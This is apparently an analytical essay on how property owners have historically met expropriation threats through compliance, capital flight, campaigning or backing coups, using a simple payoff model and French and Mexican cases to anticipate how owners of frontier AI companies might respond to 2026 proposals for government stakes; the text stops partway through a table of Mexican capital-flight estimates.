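# How Owners Have Responded to Threats of Expropriation, and What This Predicts for Frontier AI

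## What an expropriation threat is, and why it concerns AI owners

Expropriation is a government's taking of private property, with or without payment. Throughout the twentieth century, revolutionary governments took estates and factories, elected ones took coal mines and railways, and some military ones broke up plantations. Owners usually had months or years between the first serious threat and the taking, during which they could move their money, let the property decay, bargain, sue, pay for campaigns, look for political protectors or, at the extreme, back a coup.

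In 2026 the owners of American artificial intelligence companies began to hear threats of this kind. A senator introduced a bill to put half the shares of the large AI companies into a public fund, and the president talked about government stakes in the same firms. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said he had spent six months telling fellow executives "we're going to be nationalized" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Researchers had already begun to ask how a government takeover might work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher 2025) lists about 400 open research questions, including how a centralised US government project could bring in the other AI projects, and what can be learned from earlier partnerships between the state and private developers of security technology. The result of a takeover attempt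 would depend heavily on how the owners responded, and the history of expropriation is the largest body of evidence on that.

### The terms

Expropriation can involve anything from a farmhouse in the path of a new road, for which the highway authority pays the market price, to an entire oil industry. Nationalisation is expropriation or purchase that puts a company or industry under state ownership. Britain's Labour government nationalised the coal mines on 1 January 1947 and paid the former owners. In a land reform, the state takes land from large owners and gives or sells it to tenants, labourers or cooperatives, often holding it only briefly. In Taiwan in 1953, the government bought landlords' holdings above a ceiling, mostly with bonds, and sold the land to the tenants who farmed it. Confiscation is expropriation without meaningful compensation, as when the Bolsheviks took over Russia's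 large industry by decree in June 1918.

"With compensation" can mean the full price or a bond that loses nearly all its value to inflation within five years. The compensation share, the fraction of a property's value that the owner receives when the government takes it, is therefore a better guide than whether the law promises compensation.

A threat is credible when owners have reason to think the government is both willing and able to carry it out. Salvador Allende won Chile's presidential election in September 1970 on a programme that included nationalising the big copper mines. Rival parties also favoured the idea, and Congress approved it unanimously the following July. The American companies that owned the mines had about ten months' notice and good reason to take the threat seriously. A fringe party's decades-old promise to seize the banks is not a credible threat, because bankers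 have little reason to expect the party to gain the power to do it.

The owners whose responses shape events are those with holdings large enough to let them hire lawyers, fund a campaign or speak directly to a minister. An engineer with a few stock options also owns part of an AI company, but is not in this group. Domestic owners, such as Chilean landlords or British colliery families, live under the government that threatens them, and they have votes, relatives in parliament and sometimes friends in the army. Foreign companies have few of those ties, but most of their wealth lies elsewhere, and another government may be willing to act on their side. The frontier AI owners (the founders, shareholders and controlling partners of the companies that build the most capable models) are mostly domestic owners facing their own government, with exceptions such as the Japanese group SoftBank, a large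 investor in OpenAI.

### Five threats to an AI company

"Nationalising AI" can mean anything from a token shareholding to outright seizure. The table lists five threats, from the one that gives the government the least control to the one that gives it the most, and shows how each would affect a founder who owns 10 per cent of a company worth $100 billion.

| Threat | What the government gets | What the founder has left |
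|---|---|---|
| Small shareholding | 5 per cent of the company in new shares, without payment | 9.5 per cent, worth $9.5 billion |
| 50 per cent shareholding | Half of the company in new shares, without payment | 5 per cent, worth $5 billion at most |
| Compelled supply or operation | First call on the models or computers, or power to direct their use | 10 per cent, but no free choice of customers and uses |
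| Full purchase at market value | The whole company | $10 billion in cash |
| Confiscation | The whole company | Nothing |

The order would be different if it were based on financial loss. An investor who cares only about returns should much prefer a full purchase, which costs them nothing, to a 50 per cent shareholding. A founder who wants to decide how advanced AI gets built might prefer the shareholding. Owners of the same company can therefore disagree about the same threat.

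### Trump's small stakes

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He said there was so much money in the industry that "pieces could be given to the American public" (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). He was still pursuing the idea on 22 June, according to *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026).

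Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had not said how much it wanted to own or what it would do with the shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the equity into Trump Accounts, the administration's savings accounts for children. The only figure came from the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a 5 per cent stake in each of the leading companies, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). As of early July, Anthropic had not discussed the idea with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The government does not appear to have taken a stake in any of the three companies by December.

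The threat is credible as far as the administration's willingness goes, but its ability to carry it out is less certain. Lichtenberg noted an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the administration already holds interests in roughly 20 private companies, including the chipmaker Intel and the computer company IBM. But Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that there was no legal mechanism for the idea when Trump first raised it. Intel handed over about a tenth of its shares in August 2025 in return for federal grants that Washington had already promised. The AI developers have no grants on that scale to convert, so pressure on them would have to come through contracts, export licences or regulators. Trump did order work on a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important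 AI activity,' payable in equity*, by Leddy, quotes the Cato analyst Tad DeHaven as saying that "no formal fund exists, and one cannot be created by executive order".

An AI company's owners might also welcome the government as a small shareholder. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and a government that paid for its shares would be a new investor with plenty of money. Lichtenberg called the prospect a bailout.

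### The Sanders bill

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would impose an excise tax payable in stock. Each company covered by the bill would issue new shares to the Treasury, with no cash changing hands, until the Treasury held 50 per cent of the total, ten times Altman's figure. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, halving each existing shareholder's percentage stake.

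Several clauses close off the obvious escapes:

- The Treasury would receive its half of every class of share, so a founder who controls a company through special high-vote stock would lose that control.
- Whenever the company later issued shares, including to employees, it would owe the Treasury a matching number. That doubles the dilution from paying staff in stock.
- For a company that underpaid, the penalty formula replaces 50 per cent with 60.
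- A company that moved abroad would still count as American for tax if its former shareholders kept more than half the stock, or if its managers stayed in the United States along with at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income. Companies with substantial business in their new home country would be exempt from this rule.

Some critics expected companies to leave anyway, The Center Square reported.

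The tax would reach far more companies than the handful that make chatbots. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and computing equipment, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. A company that mixes AI with other business would have 90 days to split the two, with no shared directors and no cross-ownership. Google's parent company, for instance, could not own both its AI business and its search advertising. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, put the fund's value at $7 trillion, which implies that the companies taxed are worth about $14 trillion. Half of OpenAI, at the $850 billion valuation in Stan's headline, would make up about 6 per cent of the fund.

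A seven-member commission would vote the shares and place as many directors on each board as the stake allowed. The president would nominate its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority, but could not carry one alone. The directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the company's financial interests, and no shareholder could sue them for doing so. The private half of the company would then probably be worth less than half of the whole company's previous value, hence the "at most" in the table.

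The fund would make 5 per cent of its value available each year, which the senator's office says would pay more than $1,000 per person. The money would have to come from dividends, but Roll Call reported that Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms do not yet make a profit.

The measure would confiscate half the company in the form of a tax, since the owners would receive nothing for the shares they lost. The justification given in the bill's findings is that AI companies drew their value from books, songs, code and conversations that they took without permission or payment, so the public is collecting a debt. A tax of this kind would be new, and it is unclear whether an American court would treat it as a tax or a taking.

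The bill, numbered S. 4825 in the U.S. Senate record, is stalled. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, lists one sponsor and no action since the bill was referred to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Sanders could reintroduce it to a friendlier Congress after the Democratic gains in the November midterms, but Trump keeps the veto, as Revell (2026) observed in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, and an override takes two thirds of both chambers. Analysts in the same article expected spending on AI to stay strong in 2027, which suggests that investors do not expect to lose half of what they build. The bill matters more to owners who plan as far ahead as January 2029, when a president who shares its aims could take office and might use it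 as a starting point.

### Control without shares

Soft nationalisation means growing government control over private AI companies without a transfer of ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written in the summer of 2026, argues that it has already begun. A government has little need to own shares in a company if it can decide who sees its models, when they go on sale and whose orders come first. The essay predicts that Washington will extend its control in stages. Officials first require reports and tests that show what the companies are building. They then claim a say over risky releases and over who may hold the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Later they direct computing capacity and move some development into secure facilities. Outright nationalisation becomes a serious option only if all this fails, or in a crisis.

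Requiring reports and tests is ordinary regulation and takes nobody's property. Only the last of these stages, where the government commands supply or operation, belongs in the table above. The events of 2026 came close to that. Early in the year, Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon because it would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The essay's author thinks that officials who meet such a refusal will look for a statute that overrides it, possibly the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers. President Biden had already used that act in 2023 to make AI developers report safety tests. In June, the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's most capable model, because of a reported way to bypass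 its safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. Officials seem to have improvised the decision, and nobody could say which agency had the authority to make it.

One weakness of the staged account is that almost any new rule can pass for the next stage. American bank examiners have had free access to private banks for generations, and the banks remain private. Trump's executive order of 2 June also counts against the account, since it rejected licensing and asked companies only for voluntary access to new models for 30 days before release. The essay itself concludes that the United States is "not close to formal nationalization". Even so, compelled supply is the most credible of the five threats. It needs no new law from a divided Congress and no money to buy shares, and the Fable 5 episode showed that the administration was willing to act first and settle the legal basis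 afterwards.

Some writers in the press advocate buying AI companies outright or confiscating them. Two economists, Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, argued in May for nationalising parts of the industry. Khanna (2026) replied in *Who should own AI?* that the state would do better as a referee. Ackerman (2026) went further than the economists in October, arguing in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that a technology comparable to a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay in private hands. The closest to such a proposal in Congress is a phrase in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn about "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for AI far beyond human ability. The Cairo Review's essay interprets the phrase as contingency planning. Buying OpenAI alone at $850 billion would cost more than a tenth of what the federal government spends in a year. Taking it without payment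 would conflict with the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation.

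## How a threatened owner chooses a response

An owner who takes a threat seriously can comply, leave, campaign against the measure or back a coup. A simple model estimates the monetary cost of each choice. It assumes that owners care only about money, but many have other motives, such as a landlord defending a family's standing in the district. The model still helps show how bad an owner's other options must be before backing a coup looks sensible.

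### What each choice is worth

Suppose a holding is worth V and the government will take it with probability p, paying the compensation share c if it does. An owner who complies keeps the whole holding with probability 1 − p and receives cV with probability p. On average, complying is worth

V(1 − p(1 − c)).

The owner should expect to lose a fraction p(1 − c) of the holding. With V = 100, p = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the expected loss is 40 per cent, so complying is worth 60.

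Leaving is worth mV, where m is asset mobility, the share of the holding's value that the owner keeps after moving it out of the government's reach. At these odds, an owner does better to leave if m is above 0.6. A landowner can sell the cattle and the tractors, but few people will pay much for fields that the state is about to take. If m is 0.3, the landowner would leave with 30 and does better to stay. A financier with a securities portfolio and an m of 0.9 would leave with 90, so does better to go.

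A campaign costs k and lowers p. If spending 5 on lobbyists and advertisements cuts the probability from 0.5 to 0.3, the owner's expected value is 100 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.8) − 5, or 71. That makes a campaign the landowner's best choice, though the financier still prefers to leave. Bargaining over the price aims to raise c, the compensation share. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5, with p still at 0.5, would increase the value of complying from 60 to 75.

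A coup costs K to support and succeeds with probability q, in which case the owner keeps the holding. If it fails, the owner forfeits the holding and also suffers a further loss L, which stands for other property, years in prison or exile. Backing a coup is therefore worth

qV − (1 − q)L − K.

With q = 0.5, L = 50 and K = 5, this comes to 20, a third of what the landowner would get by doing nothing. The landowner would need to be at least 84 per cent sure of success for a coup to be worth more than the campaign.

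These figures are averages, so they make the coup look more attractive than it is. The coup leaves the owner with either 95 or a loss of 55, and most people would pay something to avoid such a gamble. Real owners can also combine responses, for example by sending securities abroad while campaigning to keep the land.

### The cornered owner

Now suppose the government is almost certain to act (p = 0.95) and will pay nothing (c = 0), and the owner can save only a tenth of the holding by leaving (m = 0.1). Campaigning is also impossible, perhaps because the government has closed the newspapers and filled the courts with its supporters. Complying is now worth 5 and leaving is worth 10. The coup is still worth 20, because its value does not depend on p, c or m. It is now the best choice only because the other options have become worse.

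| | Landowner | Financier | Cornered owner | Cornered, but c = 0.5 | Cornered, but q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 60 | 60 | 5 | 52.5 | 5 |
| Leave | 30 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Campaign | 71 | 71 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Back a coup | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Best choice | Campaign | Leave | Coup | Comply | Leave |

The last two columns show how easily the result reverses. If the government pays half the value, complying is worth 52.5, which is more than the coup is worth. Compensation of about 16 per cent would be enough. If the coup's chance of success falls to 0.3, it is worth less than zero, and the owner takes the 10 and leaves. Reopening ordinary politics could also reverse the result. A campaign costing 5 would be worth more than the coup if it brought p below 0.75, even if the owner were still likely to lose.

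The numbers are invented, and a large enough V or a small enough L would make the coup more attractive. But the coup becomes the owner's best option only if several things go wrong for the owner at once and the plotters still have a fair chance of winning.

### Exit, voice and mobility

The economist Albert Hirschman gave two of these choices their usual names. "Exit" means leaving an organisation and taking one's business elsewhere, while "voice" means staying and complaining in the hope of improving it. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, applied both terms to governments and traced the exit of wealth back to the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when a growing share of Europe's property could be moved across borders. Adam Smith, who called the owner of capital "properly a citizen of the world", saw two reasons why such property was hard to tax. An official could measure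 a field but could seldom find out how much capital a merchant had, and the merchant could move it elsewhere if the official pressed too hard.

Montesquieu welcomed the bill of exchange, a paper claim that let a trader send wealth abroad without a trace. He thought it had forced rulers to govern more wisely, since sudden seizures no longer worked. If he was right, p depends on m, because a government that knows the financiers can leave has less reason to threaten them. Hirschman agreed that mobile capital restrains governments but was much less pleased about it. He argued that by the 1970s capital often fled from governments that wanted to tax excessive privileges or share out the gains from growth, and that owners could block such reforms by threatening to move their capital.

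Hirschman also pointed out that exit is less useful to owners of capital in the largest and most powerful countries, because they feel they have nowhere else to go. He expected these owners to rely on voice instead, trying hard to shape public opinion and policy and making concessions where reform was plainly necessary. In smaller and poorer countries, where leaving was easier, he expected owners to defend capitalism less and obstruct reform more. He suggested that this might explain why anticapitalist revolutions had broken out at the edges of the capitalist world, though he admitted that this simple version did not fit an important group of small countries. His argument still shows that m depends on where an owner can go as well as on the asset. A New York banker and a Santiago banker may hold the same kinds of securities, but only the Santiago banker can flee to a bigger financial centre.

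The political scientist Carles Boix made mobility part of a theory of democracy in *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003). As Ansell and Samuels summarise it in *Inequality and Democratisation*, the rich accept majority rule more readily when their assets are mobile, because they can shield those assets from taxation, and when inequality is low, because voters then demand less from them. In the model, mobility limits what an owner can lose. If the cornered owner's other figures stay the same, a coup beats leaving only when its chance of success is above 43 per cent for an m of 0.1, 57 per cent for 0.3, and 97 per cent for 0.9. Boix's theory therefore predicts that landowners will fight hardest and financiers will mostly leave.

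### When the investment is sunk

Mobility can change over the life of a single investment. A mining company that has not yet started digging can take its money to another country, so a government that wants a mine has to offer good terms. Once the company has built the shaft, the railway and the smelter, it cannot move them, and the government can ask for more. Raymond Vernon introduced this idea, known as the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971).

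Vernon first applied the theory to oil, mining and other natural resources. Eden recounts in *The realist adjusts the sails* (2000) that by his last book, in 1998, he was describing how host governments in general courted investors with subsidies and then asked, "What have you done for me lately?" Eden adds that Vernon by then expected the governments of rich countries to ask the same of the multinationals based there. On that reading, the theory also covers domestic owners if their capital is in something like a factory or a data centre.

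Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal (2015) model this logic as bargaining in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*. Suppose a mine will earn a profit of 100 after costs. Before the company invests, neither side loses anything if the talks fail, so two equally skilled bargainers split the profit equally. The company then spends 40 that it can't recover, and the government reopens the talks. If they fail now, the company loses 40 and the government loses nothing. A deal is therefore worth 140 to the two sides together, the 100 in profit plus the 40 loss that the company avoids. If they split this gain equally, each side ends up 70 better off than if the talks had failed, so the company gets 30 (70 minus 40) and the government gets 70.

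The paper gives another reason why the agreed terms may not last. As the country develops, it needs the foreign company's skills less, so a deal that suited it at first looks too generous ten years later, even if prices have not changed. In 1997 Mongolia passed a mining law that offered investors "stability agreements", contracts that typically fix the terms for 20 to 60 years. In 2006 it introduced a windfall profits tax.

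A company that foresees this has a motive to interfere in the host country's politics before the government demands more. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal list the obvious methods: supporting a friendly party, paying bribes, and persuading the World Bank or the company's home government to put pressure on the host. Their evidence that mining companies do these things is anecdotal, but the timing they predict follows from the model. An investor can threaten to leave while its m is high, but after construction its m is low and it has to spend on k instead.

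### Promises that a government cannot keep

If compensation of 16 per cent is enough to stop the cornered owner from backing a coup, a government that wants to survive should offer it. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal assume that governments do. Much like the model here, they value a coup by weighting the results of success and failure by their probabilities. Their "consent constraint" requires the ruling majority to leave the rich at least as well off as they could expect to be by attempting a coup, so owners would have no reason to attempt one.

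Owners have still backed coups, and *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) offers an explanation. A poor majority facing a coup would like to promise the rich low taxes in future, but the danger is usually temporary. The army may sympathise with the rich this year, while the streets are full of strikers, and have lost interest by next year. Once the danger has passed, the majority has no reason to keep its promise. The rich know this, so they act while they can. *Our Argument*, a chapter in Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), describes a coup as a way to turn a temporary advantage in force into lasting control of the state.

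To add distrust to the model, suppose the government promises the cornered owner half the value of the holding, and the owner believes that it will pay with probability r and otherwise pay nothing. Complying is then worth 5 + 47.5r, which beats the coup if r is above about 0.32. If the government promises only 20 per cent, complying is worth 5 + 19r, and the owner has to be about 79 per cent sure of being paid to prefer it to the coup. A government that nobody trusts much can therefore still prevent a coup, but it has to promise a large share of the holding's value.

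The same reasoning implies that slow, well-publicized reform is dangerous, because owners learn of the loss while they can still prevent it. Acemoglu and Robinson think the expectation of radical reform made coups more likely in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. They mention the three cases in a single sentence and do not separate the owners' role from that of the army or the United States.

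One solution is to give owners a protection that the majority cannot easily withdraw. *Our Argument* gives several examples, including the House of Lords in Britain, the upper house that let Prussia's landed nobility block laws in the nineteenth century, and the constitution left by General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile, which gave conservative rural areas more than their share of seats. All of these lowered p in a way that owners could believe. A constitutional right to compensation does something similar for c, provided that the courts are independent enough to enforce it. Such protections make a democracy less democratic, and *Our Argument* warns that if the rich keep too much power, the majority gains so little from voting that it may turn to revolution.

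Acemoglu and Robinson agree with Boix that landowners are more dangerous opponents than industrialists, but they give reasons beyond the fact that land cannot move. Industrialists depend on workers turning up and suppliers extending credit, and a coup can wreck both. If the fighting destroyed a quarter of the holding's value, a successful coup would restore 75 instead of 100, and the cornered owner's gamble would be worth 7.5, less than leaving. An estate loses less from a few months of disorder. Some landlords also relied on forced or heavily controlled labour, which a democracy was likely to abolish.

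### Owners depend on one another

The model has so far covered a single owner, but a coup protects every owner in the country, including those who take no part. If a cornered owner expects others to launch a coup with an even chance of success, doing nothing gives that owner at least a 50 per cent chance of keeping 100, with no risk of prison and no cost of joining. Doing nothing is therefore worth 50 or slightly more, while joining is worth 20. Joining makes sense only if this owner's help would raise the chance of success from 50 per cent to over 70. Few owners can make that much difference, and if they all wait for others to act, there is no coup.

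This should make coups by owners rarer than the table suggests. They should be more likely where a few families or companies own most of the threatened property, or where someone else pays. An outside patron (a foreign government willing to act on the owners' side) can cover K and offer the owners refuge if the plot fails. If that cuts K to zero and L from 50 to 10, the coup is worth 45 instead of 20, even though it is no more likely to succeed. Campaigns also have free riders, but a large owner may gain enough from a campaign to pay for it alone. In the first example, the landowner spent 5 and gained 16.

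Owners who leave cause a different problem for those who stay. Shadmehr, in *Investment in the Shadow of Conflict*, studies a country where a revolution would confiscate all the capital still inside it. Owners decide how much of their movable capital to send abroad, and workers then decide whether to work or revolt. Neither group knows exactly how strong the regime is. When capital leaves, wages fall, and workers give up less by joining a revolt. The regime collapses if its strength is below

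n(1 − w/s),

where n is the share of workers who might join, w is a measure of the wage they would sacrifice and s is the satisfaction of taking part in a successful revolution. With n = 0.5, s = 2 and w = 1, the threshold is 0.25. If capital flight cuts w to 0.8, it rises to 0.3, and some regimes that would have survived now fall.

So p depends on how many owners leave, and the result can resemble a bank run. Suppose p is only 0.1 if all the financiers stay, but 0.5 if most of them leave. With c at 0.2, staying is worth 92 if everyone stays and 60 if most leave, while leaving is worth 90 either way. Every financier would prefer that they all stay, but each will leave at the first sign that the others are leaving.

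In Shadmehr's model, the rich may therefore support capital controls, which are legal limits on sending their money abroad, before they know how serious the danger will become. Controls make revolution less likely, but they also stop owners from moving their money out if they later see it coming. Owners support controls only when they would gain little by leaving, because foreign returns are low or little of their capital can move. For example, when m is 0.9, the financiers get 92 under controls that keep everybody at home and 90 by leaving. When m is 0.95, leaving is worth 95, so they would oppose the controls.

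Shadmehr's model complicates Boix's claim that capital mobility calms the rich. Shadmehr agrees that owners with money abroad have less at stake and so less reason to support repression, which he calls the Boix effect. But an easy exit also makes revolution more likely, which gives owners more reason to support repression. He calls this the Marx effect, and either effect can be stronger. Nazi Germany combined strict capital controls with the destruction of the trade unions, while the right-wing regimes in Latin America between the 1960s and the 1980s repressed workers severely and let capital move fairly freely. Shadmehr offers these cases as illustrations, and a theory that fits both is hard to refute with either. His model does show that one owner's escape can raise the danger for the rest, which Boix's argument leaves out.

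### When the autocrat is the greater danger

The coup formula assumes that a successful coup makes the holding safe. Owners have often had reason to doubt this, because generals and kings take property too. Ansell and Samuels base their objection to Boix and to Acemoglu and Robinson on this point. In both theories, a rich elite fears poor voters. Ansell and Samuels think the people who matter are often newly rich, with money but no political power, and fear the ruler rather than poor voters. Such people want parliaments and courts because an autocrat cannot convincingly promise not to rob them.

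Their model has a landed elite, a rising business class and a poor majority. Under autocracy, the elite takes part of everyone else's income and spends it on itself. If the business class wins a share of power, it sets a flat tax and spends the money on public goods. As industry grows, the business class has more to lose to the elite and more resources to resist it, so it becomes more willing to rebel, and the elite may concede before it does. Inequality from industrial growth should therefore make democracy more likely, while inequality in land should make it less likely.

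The paper contrasts Britain, which widened the vote in 1867, with China in 1880. Britain's Gini coefficient (a measure of income inequality from 0 to 1) was 0.51, while China's was 0.24 because nearly everyone was equally poor. No democracy followed in China. The two countries differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much, but the paper's statistical tests point in the same direction.

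The objection makes backing a coup much less attractive to a cornered owner. If there is one chance in five that the new rulers will take the holding themselves, a successful coup is worth 80 instead of 100, and backing it is worth 10, no better than leaving. If the chance is one in three, backing it is worth about 3, less than submitting to the government that made the threat. Landowners with relatives in the officer corps could perhaps ignore this risk, but an owner with a new fortune and no military connections has to take it seriously.

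Ansell and Samuels accept that landowners fear democracy, since land is fixed and easy to take. They disagree with Boix and with Acemoglu and Robinson about newer kinds of wealth. They also set out to explain how autocracies democratize, which is a slightly different question from whether owners who already live in a democracy will help overthrow it. A manufacturer who welcomed parliament as protection against the king might still turn against it when a majority votes to take the factory.

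## Moving money and residence abroad

Capital flight is the movement of money, securities or legal residence out of a government's reach. It often begins before the government has taken anything, because an owner can act alone and in secret. Many owners send only part of their wealth somewhere safer, while they stay at home and keep running their businesses.

### Four ways out

The simplest way to move money abroad is a bank transfer. A customer pays francs into a bank in Paris, and its Geneva office credits an account there. If the law forbids this, a willing bank can record the deposit and the credit separately so that they seem unconnected. White (1981), in *An unacceptable face*, wrote that for a rich client of a French bank this was "simply a matter of bookkeeping at either end", with no courier for customs officers to catch.

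Trading companies can move money abroad by misstating prices on invoices, and the central bank sees only an ordinary trade payment. For example, an exporter ships goods worth $100 but bills the foreign buyer for $80, and the buyer pays the other $20 into the exporter's Swiss account. An importer can ask a supplier to bill $120 for a machine worth $100 and deposit the extra $20 in the importer's account abroad.

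An owner can move shares abroad without moving any money across the border. The owner sets up a holding company abroad and transfers the shares to it in exchange for shares in the holding company. A government that wants the business must then deal with a foreign company under foreign law.

Owners can also move abroad themselves. To change legal residence, they usually have to find a home in the new country, spend most of the year there and persuade the old country's tax office that the move is real. Moving can protect their income and foreign investments from a wealth tax. Neither a new residence nor a foreign holding company does much to protect a factory at home, which the state can seize wherever its owner lives.

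### Estimating what has left

Owners hide much of the money they move abroad, so economists infer the amount from gaps in the balance of payments, a country's accounts with the rest of the world. *Capital Flight and Political Risk* (Lensink, Hermes and Murinde, 1998) describes three methods, of which the residual method is the most common. Suppose a country borrows $10 billion abroad and receives $2 billion in foreign investment. It uses $5 billion to cover its current account deficit (roughly, the excess of its spending abroad over its earnings there) and adds $3 billion to the central bank's reserves. The remaining $4 billion counts as capital flight.

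The "hot money" method adds recorded short-term private outflows to the "errors and omissions" that statisticians enter to make the accounts balance. The Dooley method, after the economist Michael Dooley, is meant to count only the foreign assets whose income never appears in the accounts. In Lensink and colleagues' data, its results correlate closely with those of the residual method (0.92), while the hot money results correlate less closely with both (about 0.67).

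None of these methods can identify a motive. A family that buys American shares to spread its risks looks the same as one that buys them because it fears confiscation. *Measuring capital flight* raises this problem in comparing methods across 116 countries. False invoices also cause errors. If an exporter hides $20 abroad, the recorded deficit is $20 too large and the residual misses the money. If an importer understates the price of a machine to save on tariffs, the recorded deficit is too small and the residual counts some of the money paid for the machine as flight.

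### France under the Popular Front

The Popular Front, an alliance of Socialists, Communists and Radicals, won the French elections on 3 May 1936. It planned to nationalise the arms industry and end the largest shareholders' control of the Bank of France, and many owners feared worse. Within a week, gold was leaving France faster than in the previous week, when £16 million had left, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *At Increasing Rate* (1936). Léon Blum, the incoming prime minister, reportedly said he did not intend to impose a capital levy, a one-off tax on wealth.

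Blum's finance minister, Vincent Auriol, estimated on 19 June 1936 that £338 million had left France since January 1935, according to United Press Association's *France's Finances*. He thought people were hoarding another £78 million in gold and £390 million in banknotes. But Blum had been in office for only two weeks of those 17 months. Owners also expected a devaluation, which gave them a reason to move money abroad whoever governed. Blum devalued the franc at the end of September, by between a quarter and a third. After a 30 per cent devaluation, anyone who had bought gold in the spring could bring back 143 francs for every 100 taken out.

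The devaluation did not end the capital flight. Blum announced a "pause" in his reforms in February 1937, but TIME reported that by June money was leaving for the third time since he took office, and the Bank of France raised its main interest rate from 4 to 6 per cent. The Senate refused Blum the emergency financial powers he asked for, and he resigned. *The French Crisis*, a newspaper article from about ten days after the refusal, put the average loss of gold at £16 million a week, the same as before he took office.

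### Paribas and the nationalisations of 1981–82

France already restricted capital outflows through exchange controls when the Socialists won the presidency in May 1981, and the new government tightened them. Owners had known for years that the left planned to nationalise the big banks and industrial groups. In *Paribas, France's Largest Bank, Rocked by Asset Stripping Scandal*, Brooks (1981) put the outflow from when the Socialists came to power until December at $9 billion. Brooks was writing in an advocacy magazine and gave no source for the figure, so it should be treated with caution.

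The escape of part of Paribas is much better documented. In the late 1970s the bank's board feared a left-wing victory and set up businesses in four other European countries to move capital out of French jurisdiction, according to *Compagnie Financiere de Paribas*, a company history. In 1981 its chairman, Pierre Moussa, who had friends among the new ministers, first tried to bargain. He proposed splitting off the foreign businesses into a company in which the state would hold only 20 per cent, arguing that foreign clients would desert a state-owned bank. Multinational Monitor (1981) quoted the head of an American investment bank, partly owned by Paribas, who saw "no question" of keeping the French state as a partner.

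The government's bill of 17 September covered the whole group, though the government promised to sell the foreign holdings later. Brooks describes how part of the group escaped nationalisation. Paribas transferred almost $200 million of foreign assets from the French parent company to its Swiss subsidiary, Paribas-Suisse, and moved the parent's shares in Paribas-Suisse to other subsidiaries. In October a Swiss company called Pargesa, backed by friendly investors from New York and Canada, offered $420 million for Paribas-Suisse. The finance minister, Jacques Delors, forced Moussa to oppose the bid in public, but the parent no longer held enough shares to block it. Pargesa bought 60 per cent of Paribas-Suisse, which held nearly 40 per cent of the group's foreign business. White reports that a Belgian affiliate also escaped.

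The state lost mainly control rather than money, because any Paribas subsidiary that sold shares to Pargesa received the price, and the state was about to own those subsidiaries.

The government could find nothing illegal in the sale, so it instead prosecuted Moussa over 450 illegal Swiss accounts, which customs officers had discovered in a raid on the bank a year earlier. Such cases usually ended in a quiet fine. The Communist senators Dumont, Beaudeau and colleagues (1981) wanted to go further, and their *Proposition de résolution tendant à la création d'une commission d'enquête* called for an inquiry that would propose ways to cancel the transactions.

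Few French business leaders defended Moussa. His board disowned him, and he resigned on 21 October. Three of the directors ran companies the state was also about to take over. Brooks thought business leaders feared the affair would strengthen the radicals in the government. Shadmehr's model predicts this kind of conflict, in which one owner's escape increases the danger for those who cannot follow.

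### Mexico in 1982

In Mexico, residents moved money abroad before the government decided to nationalise the banks. Oil prices fell in mid-1981, and investors could see that the peso was overvalued. Buffie (1990), in *The Lopez Portillo Administration*, recounts that the government let the peso depreciate by only 9 per cent a year and borrowed another $20.3 billion abroad in 1981, while residents bought dollars and sent them abroad. A 40 per cent devaluation in February 1982 did not restore confidence. On 20 August the government suspended repayments of principal on the public sector's foreign bank loans. On 1 September President José López Portillo nationalised the private banks and imposed exchange controls.

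Buffie compares two sets of estimates of the capital flight, one by the economists Robert Cumby and Richard Levich and the other by Ernesto Zedillo, who later became Mexico's president. The figures below are in billions of dollars, and a minus sign means money came back.

| Estimate | 1977–82 | 1981–82 alone | 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumby and Levich | 31.7 | 15.8 | 11.7 |
| Zedillo | 18.3 | 18.0 | 2.4 |
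| Zedillo, counting interest left abroad | 29.6 | 23.1 | 3.4 |
| Cumby and Levich, corrected for false invoices | 24.8 | 12.8 | 6.9 |
| Zedillo, corrected for false invoices | 11.4 | 14.9 | −2.4 |
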